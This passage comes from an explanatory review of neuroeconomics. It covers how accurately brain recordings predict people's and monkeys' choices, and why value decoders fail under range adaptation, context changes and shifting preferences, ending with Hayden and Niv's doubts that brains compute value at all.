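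For the remaining 17 people, the researchers put each snack in only one pair and held out two pairs at a time, so the decoder had to predict choices between snacks whose names and ranks it could not have learned. The table shows the results, with chance at 50% in every row. The last column gives the accuracy implied by the decoder's own probabilities.

| Prediction | Held out | Accuracy | Implied accuracy |
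|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choices, all 17 people | Both snacks | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| The same, for the 9 people with significant results | Both snacks | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| The same, for the other 8 people | Both snacks | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| Whether a group rates a snack above the median | The snack | 73% | 79% |
| The same, for a different group of people | The snack and the people | 60.3% | 79.7% |

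Smith and colleagues quote the 68% in the second row in their introduction and conclusion. That figure averages only the nine people whose results were significantly better than chance, and selecting people for their high scores raises the average. To pass a test at the usual 5% level, a person needs 32 correct predictions out of 50. If all 17 people had been equally readable, with a true accuracy of 61.3%, about seven would still have passed by luck, and those seven would have averaged 68%. So the 68% alone is no evidence that some people are easier to read than others, and 61% is the better summary of the method.

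However, separate evidence suggests that the people did differ. For one of the nine, the decoder was right more often when it was more confident. In the fifth of that person's choices where it was most confident, its average confidence was 93% and its accuracy was 84%. For the other eight people, its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Luck in the number of correct predictions would not easily produce that difference.

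The decoder was as confident about people whose choices it could not predict as about those whose choices it could. Smith and colleagues tested whether response speed in the scanner, strength of preference or head movement could distinguish the two groups, but none was related to accuracy. The only way to find out whether the decoder worked for a given person was to compare its predictions with that person's real choices. This is a problem because the method is intended for cases where nobody can observe the choices.

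The result for new people is also weaker than it sounds, because it is about group averages. Smith and colleagues fitted the decoder on the average responses of 14 people and tested it on the average of the other 13, repeating this for 200 random splits. The 60.3% is for predicting whether the second group as a whole would rate a snack above the median. A version that predicted the rating itself explained 9% of the variation between snacks, compared with 20% when the fitting and testing used the same people. Smith and colleagues report no test of a decoder fitted on one group and used to predict a single new person's choices.

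Accuracy fell when the researchers restricted the decoder to the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, the areas the last section would suggest using. They explain that scanner signals from those areas are noisy, and that attention and arousal also rise with value, so many other voxels help predict choices. Part of the 61% may therefore come from people becoming more attentive or aroused when they see a snack they like.

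Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) reached a similar figure in *Appearance Matters*, predicting choices between two food packages with 61.2% accuracy at best. The brain areas that predicted choices most accurately included one that processes vision, so the decoder may have relied partly on what the packages looked like.

### Reading a choice while it happens

Electrodes are fast enough to follow a decision as it unfolds. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) decoded value from groups of OFC cells moment by moment while monkeys deliberated between two pictures. The decoded signal switched back and forth between the values of the two options, and the pattern of switching predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate. This seems to show the comparison in progress, which is different from predicting the choice. However,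 the decoder may have detected which option the monkey was considering rather than how much the monkey valued it.

Rouse and colleagues saw something related in their own recordings. In earlier time windows they could decode the value of the first picture a monkey looked at, and in later ones the value of the second. Other studies they cite found that the first sign of a picture's value appears in the OFC about 200 milliseconds after the picture is seen. Their decoder predicted which picture the monkey would take, and it was right more than 70% of the time on average across 23 sessions. The electrodes picked up different cells each day, so the researchers fit a new decoder for every session and tested it on held-out trials from that session.

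However, there were only 12 pictures, which make 132 possible pairs counting viewing order, and a session had several hundred trials. The training data therefore included all or nearly all of the pictures and most of the pairs. The decoder may have identified the pictures and learned their ranks from the choices, as in the result that at first misled Smith and colleagues. Rouse and colleagues plan to test for this by leaving some pictures out of training.

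Their results on easy and hard trials are more informative than the average. The monkeys almost never passed up a picture worth at least two more drops than the other, but the decoder was far from 100% accurate on these trials, so always predicting the larger reward would have beaten it. When the two pictures were worth the same number of drops, that rule is no help, and the decoder still did better than chance. Rouse and colleagues conclude that it can detect trial-to-trial changes in the monkey's own sense of value. But a monkey may consistently prefer one of two pictures worth the same amount, and a decoder that recognises the pictures could learn this habit. A fair test of the two explanations would be whether the decoder can tell when a monkey is about to depart from its usual choice for the same pair.

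A better decoder would probably not have raised the 70% by much. Rouse and colleagues compared a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) trained by trial and error with two more conventional decoders, and found no significant difference between them when all the data were available. They traced most of the decoders' uncertainty to variability in the recordings. The small number of recorded cells may explain the limit. In the last section's example, 100 cells gave an accuracy of 84%, but 28 of them, about the number that Rouse and colleagues recorded per session, would give 70%. The match is partly a coincidence, because distinguishing high from low value is a different task from predicting a choice, but it shows that the number of electrodes can limit accuracy to 70%. Rouse and colleagues also expect more cells to help, because OFC neurons share little noise.

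### Asking, or just watching

Asking people to rate snacks is cheaper than recording their brains, and in the experiment by Smith and colleagues it also predicted their choices better. The people who chose between 50 pairs took the snack they rated higher 85% of the time, while the decoder predicted their choices correctly 61% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, since people gave them after choosing and may have wanted to be consistent, but the gap is large.

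A weaker predictor can still add something to a stronger one, so the decoder should be judged by what it adds once the ratings are known. Smith and colleagues did not try to measure this, but we can make a rough calculation by assuming that the two sources make independent mistakes and that the reliability of each is the same for every pair of snacks. When the ratings and the decoder both favor the same snack, the chance that the person takes it rises from 85% to 90%. When they favor different snacks, the chance that the person takes the higher-rated one falls to 78%. The higher-rated snack is the best guess in both cases, so the decoder changes only how confident one should be in the prediction. It could change the prediction itself when a person gives two snacks the same score, and the equal-value trials in the monkey experiment are the same kind of case.

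Past choices are an even stronger alternative to brain data for predicting what someone will choose. The failed first version of the snack experiment reached over 80% accuracy largely because it drew on earlier choices involving the same snacks. Brain data can matter more when no such choices exist, and Smith and colleagues gave this as their reason for the research. One of their examples was estimating what people would pay to prevent environmental damage.

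In monkeys, Rouse and colleagues tried to predict choices sooner with a second decoder, which forecast the rest of a trial's neural activity from its opening moments. Using neural activity alone, this decoder was near chance early in the trial. When they also gave it the identities of the pictures on offer, it could predict choices accurately about 300 milliseconds earlier than neural activity alone allowed.

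People's answers can also be wrong in predictable ways. Smith and colleagues cite a large literature showing that people answering hypothetical questions overstate what they would pay and lean towards options that seem virtuous. A decoder fitted to real choices might correct for this. Some evidence suggests that brain activity can add to what people report. According to *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising*, Knutson and colleagues predicted purchases more accurately from activity in the nucleus accumbens, the right insula and the medial prefrontal cortex than from people's ratings alone. But the recordings came from people deciding whether to buy, so the result is weaker evidence about values when no one is making a choice.

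### Forecasting a crowd

The strongest claim that brain activity adds information beyond behaviour is about the choices of groups. Neuroscience News' *Brain Activity Can Predict Crowd Behavior* describes two 2025 experiments in which Genevsky, Tong and Knutson scanned about 40 people at a time and compared them with thousands of people online. Participants decided whether to fund real film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in one experiment, and whether to keep watching short YouTube videos in the other. The researchers tested which measurements from the small group were associated with the choices of the large one.

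Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure at the front and bottom of the striatum, was consistently associated with what the online participants chose. The scanned group's own choices forecast the online choices well only when the two groups were similar, whereas forecasts from brain activity were significant either way. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the accumbens reflects an early feeling of liking or disliking that most people share, while activity elsewhere in the brain adds each person's own concerns before the final choice.

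Earlier studies of appeals for small loans and crowdfunding found that activity in both the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what the people scanned would do, but only accumbens activity forecast how well the appeals did online. In a study of antismoking advertisements, however, the medial prefrontal response correlated with the number of people who called a helpline afterwards.

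A simple model shows how part of the process behind a choice can forecast other people's choices better than the choice itself does. Suppose a film's success with any group depends equally on a first reaction that everyone shares and on tastes peculiar to that group. If the scanned group has the same tastes as the online crowd, the correlation between their choices is 1. If the two groups' tastes are unrelated, it drops to 0.5. Now suppose accumbens activity tracks only the shared reaction, plus noise with half the reaction's variance. Its correlation with the crowd's choices is 0.58 in both cases. In this model, accumbens activity is the better predictor only when the scanned group is unrepresentative of the crowd.

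In this model, the brain signal forecasts well because it leaves out what is particular to the people in the scanner. That makes it useful for launching a film but of little use for learning what one of those people values. If one person loved a film that everyone else found dull, the shared reaction would not reveal it, and averaging over 40 people would obscure that person's response further. A forecast of a crowd can therefore be accurate even if the decoder behind it could not identify a single person whose preferences differ from the rest. For learning what one person values, the relevant predictions are those for individuals, which were right 61% of the time in the snack experiment.

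## Why does a decoder fitted in one context fail in another?

Almost all the accuracy figures so far come from decoders that researchers fitted and tested on the same kind of goods, in the same task and often in the same session. A linear decoder's weights are fixed, so it works only while a given pattern of activity corresponds to the same value. Cells in the OFC change how strongly they respond when the range of offers changes, and different cells may carry the value when the task changes. Even if the code stays the same, the chooser's values can change during an hour in the scanner, making the researchers' labels out of date.

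### The range of offers

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys two foods in each block of trials and found that many OFC cells fired for whichever one the monkey preferred. A cell might fire for a piece of apple when the other food was cereal, but hardly at all when the other food was a raisin, which the monkey liked better. One explanation is that these cells encode rank, and some researchers conclude from such results that the OFC represents preferences rather than values. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the cells encode value on a scale that adjusts to the foods available, so that apple is at the top when the other food is cereal and at the bottom when it is a raisin.

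Separating these explanations takes an experiment with several amounts, because when there are only two foods, the better one is always at the top of the scale. A cell that encoded rank would treat one, two and ten drops of juice as evenly spaced. But the firing of offer value cells rises roughly in a straight line with the amount of juice, as Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) confirmed in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*.

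Neuroscientists call the adjustment range adaptation. Padoa-Schioppa, who described it in 2009, models a cell's activity as

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV

Here V is the value of the offer, ΔV is the range of values on offer, c₀ is the cell's baseline rate and Δ is the span between its lowest and highest rates. Doubling the range halves the slope. Padoa-Schioppa sorted 937 responses of offer value cells, each response being one cell's activity in one time window, by the range on offer, from 2 units of value to 10, and found no significant difference between the groups. Cells that fire less as value rises adapt the same way as cells that fire more, and so do chosen value cells.

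Suppose a cell fires between 5 and 25 times a second. When offers run from 0 to 4 drops, it fires at 15 for an offer of 2 drops. When they run from 0 to 10, it fires at 9 for the same offer. A decoder fitted on the first range would use the rule *value = (rate − 5) / 5*, so on the second range it would decode the 2-drop offer as 0.8 drops.

| Drops on offer | Rate when offers run 0 to 4 | Rate when offers run 0 to 10 | Old decoder's reading in the second case |
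|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 10 | not offered | 25 | 4 |

The old decoder reads every amount as 0.4 times its true value, so it is right only about zero. It can still show which of two offers in the second session is worth more if the cells for both have rescaled alike, because both readings are off by the same factor. The comparison can be wrong if the readings come from different sessions or if the range of only one good has changed.

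Rustichini and colleagues give an example of the latter. Offers of juice A always range from 0 to 2 drops, while offers of juice B range from 0 to 5 drops in one block of trials and from 0 to 10 in another. Each group of offer value cells adapts to the range of its own juice. One drop of A therefore produces the same firing rate as 2.5 drops of B in the first block, but the same rate as 5 drops of B in the second. Someone who equated firing rates with values would conclude that the monkey's exchange rate between the juices had doubled.

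In 220 sessions, Rustichini and colleagues doubled or halved the range of one juice between blocks and compared the monkeys' exchange rates in the two blocks. The ratio of the two rates averaged 1.006, but it would have been about 2 if choices had followed the uncorrected firing rates. So if offer value cells contribute to the choice, the brain must correct for their adaptation somewhere downstream. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections leading out of these cells strengthen or weaken with the range. In that case the value of an offer depends partly on connection strengths, which an electrode in the OFC does not record.

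Adaptation is useful because a neuron's firing rate is limited and noisy. The same person might choose between ice creams on Saturday and cars on Monday. If a cell had to represent values up to $30,000 within a range of 20 spikes a second, a dollar's difference between two ice creams would change its rate by less than a thousandth of a spike a second. Rustichini and colleagues show mathematically, for a simple linear model of choice, that rescaling to the current range gives the chooser the highest average payoff even after the downstream correction.

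### Adaptation that stops partway

Neurons do not always adapt completely to the range of values on offer. If they did, an observer who knew the range could correct the decoder with one multiplication. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, changed the range between two blocks of the same session and found that the cells adapted only partially to both the highest and the lowest value. In her thesis, *Correlated Variability and Adaptation in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Economic Choice*, Conen (2018) compared the first and second halves of each block and concluded that the adaptation had already leveled off, so more trials would not have completed it.

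Suppose the cell in the example moves only halfway from its old slope of 5 spikes per drop to the fully adapted slope of 2. It then fires 12 spikes for 2 drops. The old decoder reads this as 1.4 drops, and a decoder that assumes full adaptation reads it as 3.5. To decode the value correctly, the observer has to measure how far the cells have adapted, which requires recording their responses to known values in the new context.

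Adaptation also takes time. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that some of it happens from one trial to the next, but that earlier work suggested it takes at least 10 to 20 trials to finish. A decoder fitted in the first few trials after the range changes would therefore be slightly wrong for the rest of the block. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) note in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that OFC cells do not seem to adapt to the range during forced choices, when a monkey has only one option to take. Forced choices are convenient for collecting labelled data because the experimenter controls what the monkey gets, but a decoder fitted on them could be miscalibrated for free choices.

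Scans of people show something similar. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, people chose between a fixed payment now and a varying payment later. The later payments covered a narrow range of values in one condition and a wide range in the other. Responses in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and two other regions tracked value, and were consistent with a slope of response against value that falls as the range widens.

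An observer should correct for adaptation only if the chooser does. Monkeys in the 220 sessions did, but *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* describes macaques whose choices partly rescaled along with their OFC cells. People sometimes rescale their choices too. Moneta and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to choose among outcomes worth 14 to 50 points and, separately, among outcomes worth 14 to 86. When they later chose between outcomes from different sets, they went by how good each one was within its own set. Someone who does this may take 50 points, the best of the first set, over 60 points, which is less than two-thirds of the way up the second. A decoder that reads values relative to each set's range would predict this choice correctly, but correcting it to show absolute points would make its prediction wrong.

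Brochard and Daunizeau (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, found another such shift. They reanalysed two sets of brain scans from people deciding whether to accept gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. The range of gains differed between the two studies, and so did how heavily participants weighed losses against gains and how strongly the OFC encoded gains. The two studies had different participants, so differences between the groups could account for some of this. Brochard and Daunizeau argue that OFC cells compute values from gains and losses and adapt to the range of those inputs, not to the range of the resulting values. If they are right, knowing only the range of the values is not enough to correct the decoder.

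### Changes of menu

Although cells adjust to the range of what is available, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) found in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* that the signal for a good usually does not depend on what else is on offer. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a restaurant, where a neuron that encodes the value of steak responds to steak in the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster.

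Under this property, called menu invariance, choices based on value cannot go round in a circle, except by chance when the values are close. If a diner takes steak over salmon, salmon over lobster and lobster over steak, values can explain these choices only if at least one dish is worth more on one menu than on another. Padoa-Schioppa's slides express the same condition as a product of exchange rates. If a drop of A is worth 2 drops of B, and a drop of B is worth 3 drops of C, then a drop of A should be worth 6 drops of C.

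Menu invariance and range adaptation are compatible because the menu is the other good in the same choice, while the range is the spread of amounts over many choices. If an experimenter mixed trials of apple juice against grape juice with trials of apple juice against water, the range for apple juice would be the same throughout, and a decoder for its value fitted on one kind of trial should work on the other. The separation is imperfect, though, since Conen's thesis reports that the range of one juice influenced how cells for the other juice adapted.

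Conen cites evidence that a cell's category (offer value, chosen value or chosen juice) also stays the same when a new set of juices is offered. This is the most encouraging kind of context change for a decoder, but also the mildest, because each juice keeps its value and only the alternatives to it change.

### When the value axis turns

In *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, Elston and Wallis (2025) tested a harsher change, in which the same picture was worth different amounts at different times. They trained two male macaques to choose between pictures that stood for amounts of apple juice. Before each choice, a cue told the monkey whether the trial was in state A or state B. In state A, for example, a lollipop was worth four drops and a postbox one, and in state B these values were swapped. The state varied unpredictably from trial to trial,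 so the monkeys had to use the cue because they could not learn by trial and error which picture was currently good.

The task used eight pictures, two for each of four levels of reward, and four cues, two for each state. The duplicates let Elston and Wallis separate a cell's response to a picture's value from its response to how the picture looked. On each trial the monkey saw a cue for 600 milliseconds and then, after a short gap, either two pictures (80% of trials) or one. It chose a picture by moving its eyes to it and holding them there. The monkeys clearly knew what the pictures were worth in each state, since one chose the better picture 98% of the time in both states, and the other did so 95% of the time in state A and 93% in state B.

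Elston and Wallis recorded from the OFC and from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory and for keeping track of where one is. In the two monkeys, 36% and 45% of OFC cells and 27% and 43% of hippocampal cells encoded value in at least one state. For each cell, they measured how steeply its firing changed with value in state A and in state B. In the hippocampus, a cell with a steep slope in one state tended to have a steep slope in the other. In the OFC, the slopes in the two states were unrelated, and many cells encoded value in only one state.

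The same result appears in the population as a whole. If each trial is plotted as a point, with one axis per cell, the points for one state shift roughly along a line as value rises. This line is the state's value axis. Elston and Wallis reduced the recordings to the few dimensions that held over 95% of the variation between conditions, found the value axis for each state, and measured the angle between the two axes. The average angle was 34° in the hippocampus and 77° in the OFC.

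An angle like this gives an idealised measure of how much of the value signal an old decoder still captures. A decoder fitted in state A measures movement along state A's axis. If value in state B moves the activity along a line at an angle θ to that axis, the decoder detects a fraction cos θ of the movement. That fraction is about 0.83 for the hippocampal angle of 34° and 0.22 for the OFC angle of 77°, so a three-drop difference in state B would be decoded as about 2.5 drops from the hippocampus and 0.7 drops from the OFC.

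The formula from the earlier example of pooled cells converts the cosine into an accuracy. Suppose a decoder distinguishes high from low value with d′ = 2 in the state where the observer fitted it, so it is right 84% of the time. If the noise is the same in every direction, d′ in the other state is multiplied by the cosine. Accuracy would then be 80% for the hippocampus and 59% for the OFC, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

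Elston and Wallis also trained a linear classifier to sort trials from one state into the four levels of value, using 19 trials per level. They tested it on a held-out trial of each level from the same state and on held-out trials from the other state, and repeated this for many random samples of trials and neurons. Decoding was strong within each state and much weaker across states.

Decoding across states also fell sharply in the hippocampus, where the 34° angle would predict only a small loss. A decoder for four levels depends on where each level falls along the axis as well as on the axis's direction. If a change of state shifts all the activity by a constant amount, the decoder can assign every picture to the wrong level even if the axis has not rotated. So the cosine is best seen as an estimate of the loss from rotation alone, and a real decoder can lose more.

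Elston and Wallis attribute the difference between their results and the menu studies to conflict. In the menu experiments, nothing about apple juice paired with cherry contradicted what the monkey knew about cherry paired with grape, so one set of values was enough for every trial. When the same picture is worth four drops in one state and one drop in the other, one set of values cannot cover both. They cite theories in which an animal uses only as many separate states as a task requires, and adds one only when the evidence conflicts with the existing states. If this account is right, a decoder should fail when an option's worth changes between contexts, but keep working when only the other options change.

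The hippocampus may switch the code. Hippocampal cells encoded the state as soon as the cue appeared, whereas OFC cells encoded it mainly once the pictures appeared. In between, theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) were synchronised across the two areas, and the waves in the hippocampus tended to lead. During the cue, OFC cells that would later encode the state were already timing their spikes to this rhythm but firing no more than usual, so a decoder that counted OFC spikes would have found almost no sign of the state at that point. The evidence is correlational, because Elston and Wallis did not silence or stimulate either area.

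In people, context can be decoded from the same brain areas that carry value. In an experiment by Moneta and colleagues, people learned how many points four colours and four directions of motion were worth. They then chose between moving coloured patterns, and a cue told them whether colour or motion counted. The researchers decoded value from the vmPFC, and they could also decode which feature counted from the voxels that responded to value, even though the two contexts were matched in value. The vmPFC also carried the value that the ignored feature would have had if it had counted. This value competed with the relevant one and was weaker when the context signal was strong. On trials with a weak context signal, a value decoder might therefore partly read the value of the ignored feature.

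### Values that move during the session

The decoders in these examples fail because the brain's code has changed. A decoder can also fail when the code is stable but the chooser's values have changed since the researchers measured them.

Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed data from 30 people who said how much they would pay, from $0 to $3, for each of 60 snacks. Each person then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks inside a scanner. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Most models of choice attribute the other choices to noise. Zylberberg and colleagues suspected that some of them reflected real changes in how people valued the snacks, because someone thinking about salt on one trial might still be thinking about it on the next.

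Some pairs of snacks appeared twice in the session. People were less likely to choose the same snack both times when the two trials were further apart. Fixed values with independent noise on each trial would give the same level of agreement at any gap. However, agreement could also fall with the gap if people sometimes remembered their earlier choice and repeated it, without any change in what they wanted.

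To estimate the changes, Zylberberg and colleagues used a simple procedure called Reval. It starts with the prices that a person gave, and after each choice it raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same fixed amount. They fitted this amount to each person, and it averaged $0.18. Suppose someone prices crisps at $1.60 and pretzels at $1.50 but then chooses the pretzels. With the average adjustment, Reval raises pretzels to $1.68 and lowers crisps to $1.42, which reverses their order. Each snack appeared seven times, so one that a person always chose or always rejected would move by $1.26 on a scale that only runs to $3.

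The updated values predicted choices better than the original prices did. They also matched the vmPFC signal more closely and predicted how long people took to choose, which the researchers had not used to fit them. The better prediction of choices would be weak evidence on its own that values move, because people may have misjudged their prices at the start, and each choice would then correct the error. The fading agreement between repeated choices and the closer match to the vmPFC are harder to explain that way.

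By the end of the scan, prices collected before it may be poor labels for a decoder. A decoder fitted to those prices will learn to reproduce them and will look inaccurate when it picks up the later values. Changes in value may also explain part of the difference between this experiment and the one by Smith and colleagues, whose participants took their higher-rated snack 85% of the time. Those participants rated the snacks after choosing, when any changes had already happened.

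Researchers usually hold out trials at random, which can hide this problem because each test trial has training trials just before and after it, with nearly the same values. Fitting the decoder on the first half of a session and testing it on the second would be a stricter test, and a better indication of whether the decoder will work next week.

### Pictures and sounds

Shuster and Levy, who presented lotteries by sight or by sound, found sense-specific value codes only in the sensory areas. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) found such codes in the frontal lobe too.

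Their 20 participants repeatedly chose between a low and a high tone, a green and a red checkerboard, or a tone and a checkerboard. A reward was available on about a third of the trials, and the share of rewards going to each option varied between blocks, so participants had to track each option's recent rewards to do well. Dang and colleagues estimated the value of each option from its recent rewards, giving more weight to the latest ones. These values correctly predicted 74% of choices in blocks that weren't used for fitting.

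The lateral and posterior OFC had value signals specific to pictures or to sounds, and the vmPFC had a signal that followed value for both. To check that the OFC was not just responding to the pictures and sounds themselves, the researchers ran a control task with the same stimuli, in which people kept or switched their last choice according to a coloured cue. The sense-specific value signals were absent in that task.

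The difference from Shuster and Levy's result may be partly due to the task. People in the newer experiment had to update the value of particular tones and colours from one trial to the next, so the brain had to track which ones were being rewarded as well as how much. The anatomy also fits, because the lateral and posterior OFC receive separate inputs from the visual and auditory areas, whereas the vmPFC receives few direct sensory inputs. Dang and colleagues' analysis of how the areas influenced each other suggests that signals pass in both directions between the sensory areas, the OFC and the vmPFC.

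A decoder fitted to the lateral OFC while people looked at pictures will therefore probably fail on sounds, but one fitted to the vmPFC has a better chance of working. Moneta and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers decoded value from the vmPFC across tasks with different goals. Context sensitivity seems to be lower in the vmPFC than in the lateral OFC. As with snacks and mugs, though, a scan cannot show that the same vmPFC cells respond to both pictures and sounds.

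### Refitting the decoder

In Elston and Wallis's experiment, the value axis rotated between states. The four reward levels lay in the same order along a line in each state, and a rigid rotation was enough to match one line to the other. Elston and Wallis used the known values of the pictures to make this match. Their within-state results show that a separate decoder for each state works well, even though a decoder carried over from the other state does badly.

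An observer with labelled data from both states can sometimes use a single decoder for both. Suppose one cell fires in proportion to value only in state A, another does so only in state B, and each stays at its baseline otherwise. A decoder fitted in state A puts all its weight on the first cell, so its output doesn't track value in state B. A decoder fitted to trials from both states adds the two cells together and works in both. With the OFC angle of 77° and the d′ of 2 from the earlier example, this combined decoder would be right 78% of the time in either state, compared with 84% for a decoder fitted to that state alone and 59% for one fitted to the other state. These figures assume that the change of state only rotates the axis and doesn't also shift the activity.

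No such compromise works for range adaptation if all the cells rescale together. In the earlier example, 15 spikes a second means 2 drops when offers run up to 4, but 5 drops when they run up to 10. Any fixed rule for turning firing rates into values will be wrong in at least one session. The observer needs to know the range and multiply by it, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two signals.

A model of the adaptation can fill this gap. Brochard and Daunizeau fitted artificial neural networks to the gambling choices of participants in their two studies. In some networks, the connections adjusted to the range of recent gains and losses by a rule that needed no feedback. Only these networks generalised from one group of participants to the other, and they also predicted the pattern of information in the OFC without being fitted to it.

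To choose between decoders, an observer also has to know which context the chooser is in. Elston and Wallis knew because they had set the cue. In other situations, the observer might have to decode the context first, as Moneta and colleagues did from the vmPFC, and then apply the weights for that context. This works only for contexts the observer has already sampled, and the same limit applies to a language model given a new persona.

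The observer also can't always work out a new context from the recordings alone. If the four reward levels are roughly evenly spaced, they form a line that looks the same from either end. Someone who had recorded the OFC in state B, but had never seen the monkey choose there, could find the line but couldn't tell which end stood for four drops and which for one. Observing a few of the monkey's choices in state B would be enough to identify the ends.

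## Is the decoded quantity value, or something that accompanies it?

Researchers who refit a decoder for each new context assume that there is a value to find each time. Hayden and Niv question this. They accept that activity in the OFC correlates with value as researchers measure it, but argue that in many experiments the brain may not be computing value at all. By value they mean a single number for the worth of an item, on one scale that covers every kind of good. The scale must be cardinal, so the distances between numbers matter as well as their order, and an item must have its number even when nothing else is on offer. They claim that brains usually choose without such a number, but not that brains can never produce one.

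### Choosing without values

A very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. If two options are almost equally good, the chooser can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. Hayden and Niv think many everyday choices are like this. They point to heuristics, simple rules for choosing without computing an overall value. One example is the priority heuristic of Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in which people compare the options on one feature, choose if that feature separates them, and otherwise move on to the next.

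Suppose someone looking for a flat takes the cheaper of two if their rents differ by more than $100, and otherwise takes the larger. Flat A costs $1,000 and has 60 square metres, B costs $1,080 and has 70, and C costs $1,160 and has 80. This person takes B over A and C over B because the rents are close, but takes A over C because A is $160 cheaper. These choices form a cycle, so no set of values can explain them. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three flats the same score, since each wins one comparison and loses one, and it would predict a coin toss for choices that the rule makes with certainty.

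If the rents on offer varied more widely, the same rule would produce few circles. A researcher could then fit values that fell as rent rose and predicted the choices well. A cell that responded only to rent would correlate strongly with these values, even though the chooser never combined rent and size into one number. Hayden and Niv make the general point that because researchers fit value to choices, anything that influences the choices will correlate with value.

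Honeybees choosing a new home are one of their examples. Potential sites differ on about 20 features, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout judges only three or four of these, and poorly, then signals to the swarm how good the site seemed. Sites compete for supporters until one has enough. Each scout's signal is weakly correlated with the site's overall quality. An observer who averaged many scouts' signals could estimate that quality fairly well, as in the earlier example of pooled cells, although no bee knows it and the swarm never computes the average.

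### An actor without values

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, offers another way to choose without a value for each option. In an actor–critic system, the critic estimates the future reward from the current situation, and the actor holds a tendency to take each action. That tendency strengthens when the action brings more reward than the critic estimated and weakens when it brings less.

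Hayden and Niv give an example with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the actor starts by choosing all four equally often, an accurate critic estimates an average of 2.25 drops. The first two actions yield less than this and become rarer, while the last two yield more and become more common. The critic's estimate then rises towards 3, until the last two actions yield no more than expected. By then, chance may have led the actor to choose one of them more often than the other. The actor can end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

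This behaviour is optimal, but an observer can't recover the rewards from the weights. The fourth action is as good as the third but has the same weight as the worst action. The critic doesn't help, because it stores only one number for the whole situation, about 3 drops. An observer who read both the weights and the critic perfectly would know what the system does and how much reward it expects, but not which action would be best if the third stopped giving reward. Even partway through learning, with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, the fourth action's weight is closer to the second's than to the third's.

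Some experiments suggest that people learn in a similar way. Li and Daw (2011) showed participants both what they had won and what the rejected option would have paid. A learner who tracks the value of each option should update each from its own result. According to Hayden and Niv, both behaviour and signals in the basal ganglia (the deep structures that include the striatum) suggested instead that people updated the two options in opposite directions, as they would if they were learning which one to prefer. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn about one pair of options that sometimes brought rewards and another pair that sometimes brought punishments. When later choosing between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, people tended to take the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. But a chooser who values each option relative to its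 own pair would make the same mistake, so this result is consistent with either a learned policy or values that adapt to the context.

The four-action example also leaves out the way the amounts of juice change from trial to trial in the experiments. A monkey that trades one drop of A for 4.1 drops of B needs a rule that covers many combinations, such as taking A whenever 4.1 times the drops of A exceeds the drops of B. This rule is a policy, but it includes the exchange rate, and following it requires something close to comparing values. The more widely the offers vary, the harder it is for a system to choose well without computing something from which an observer could recover values.

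### No measure apart from behaviour

Researchers can check whether a decoded signal is value only by comparing it with behaviour, and different kinds of behaviour give different answers. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 30% chance of $30, so that both pay $9 on average. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that with gambles like these, people often choose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. A decoder fitted to these people's prices would rank the two gambles in the opposite order from one fitted to their choices.

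Lichtenstein and Slovic explained these preference reversals by proposing that people have no stored values and construct a preference when asked for one. On this view, a price and a choice come from two different procedures, and neither reveals a true value. A stored value could also account for the reversals if it changed with the question, or with whatever the chooser last saw or ate. But as Hayden and Niv point out, a value that can change with every recent event could fit any choice, and then it explains no more than the events themselves.

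They call the deeper difficulty the neuroeconomic relativity problem. Suppose researchers find cells whose firing matches value perfectly, as far as anyone can measure value from preferences. To show that these are value cells and not preference cells, the researchers would need to see which one the cells follow when value and preference differ. But their only evidence of value is preference. If the two never measurably differ, the test is impossible, and if they do, it is unclear how to define value.

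Hayden and Niv think some experiments come close to separating value from what accompanies it. In the cue-approach task, developed by Tom Schonberg and colleagues, people press a button when a cue accompanies certain items, and they later choose those items more often. The items have not become more rewarding in any obvious way, yet activity in areas associated with value, including the OFC, changes along with the preferences. Hayden and Niv take this to suggest that the activity follows preference. A defender of value signals could answer that the training changed how much people wanted the items, which is what subjective value means. The experiment counts against value signals only if an item has an economic worth apart from what people prefer, and Hayden and Niv say the field still needs a definition that allows this.

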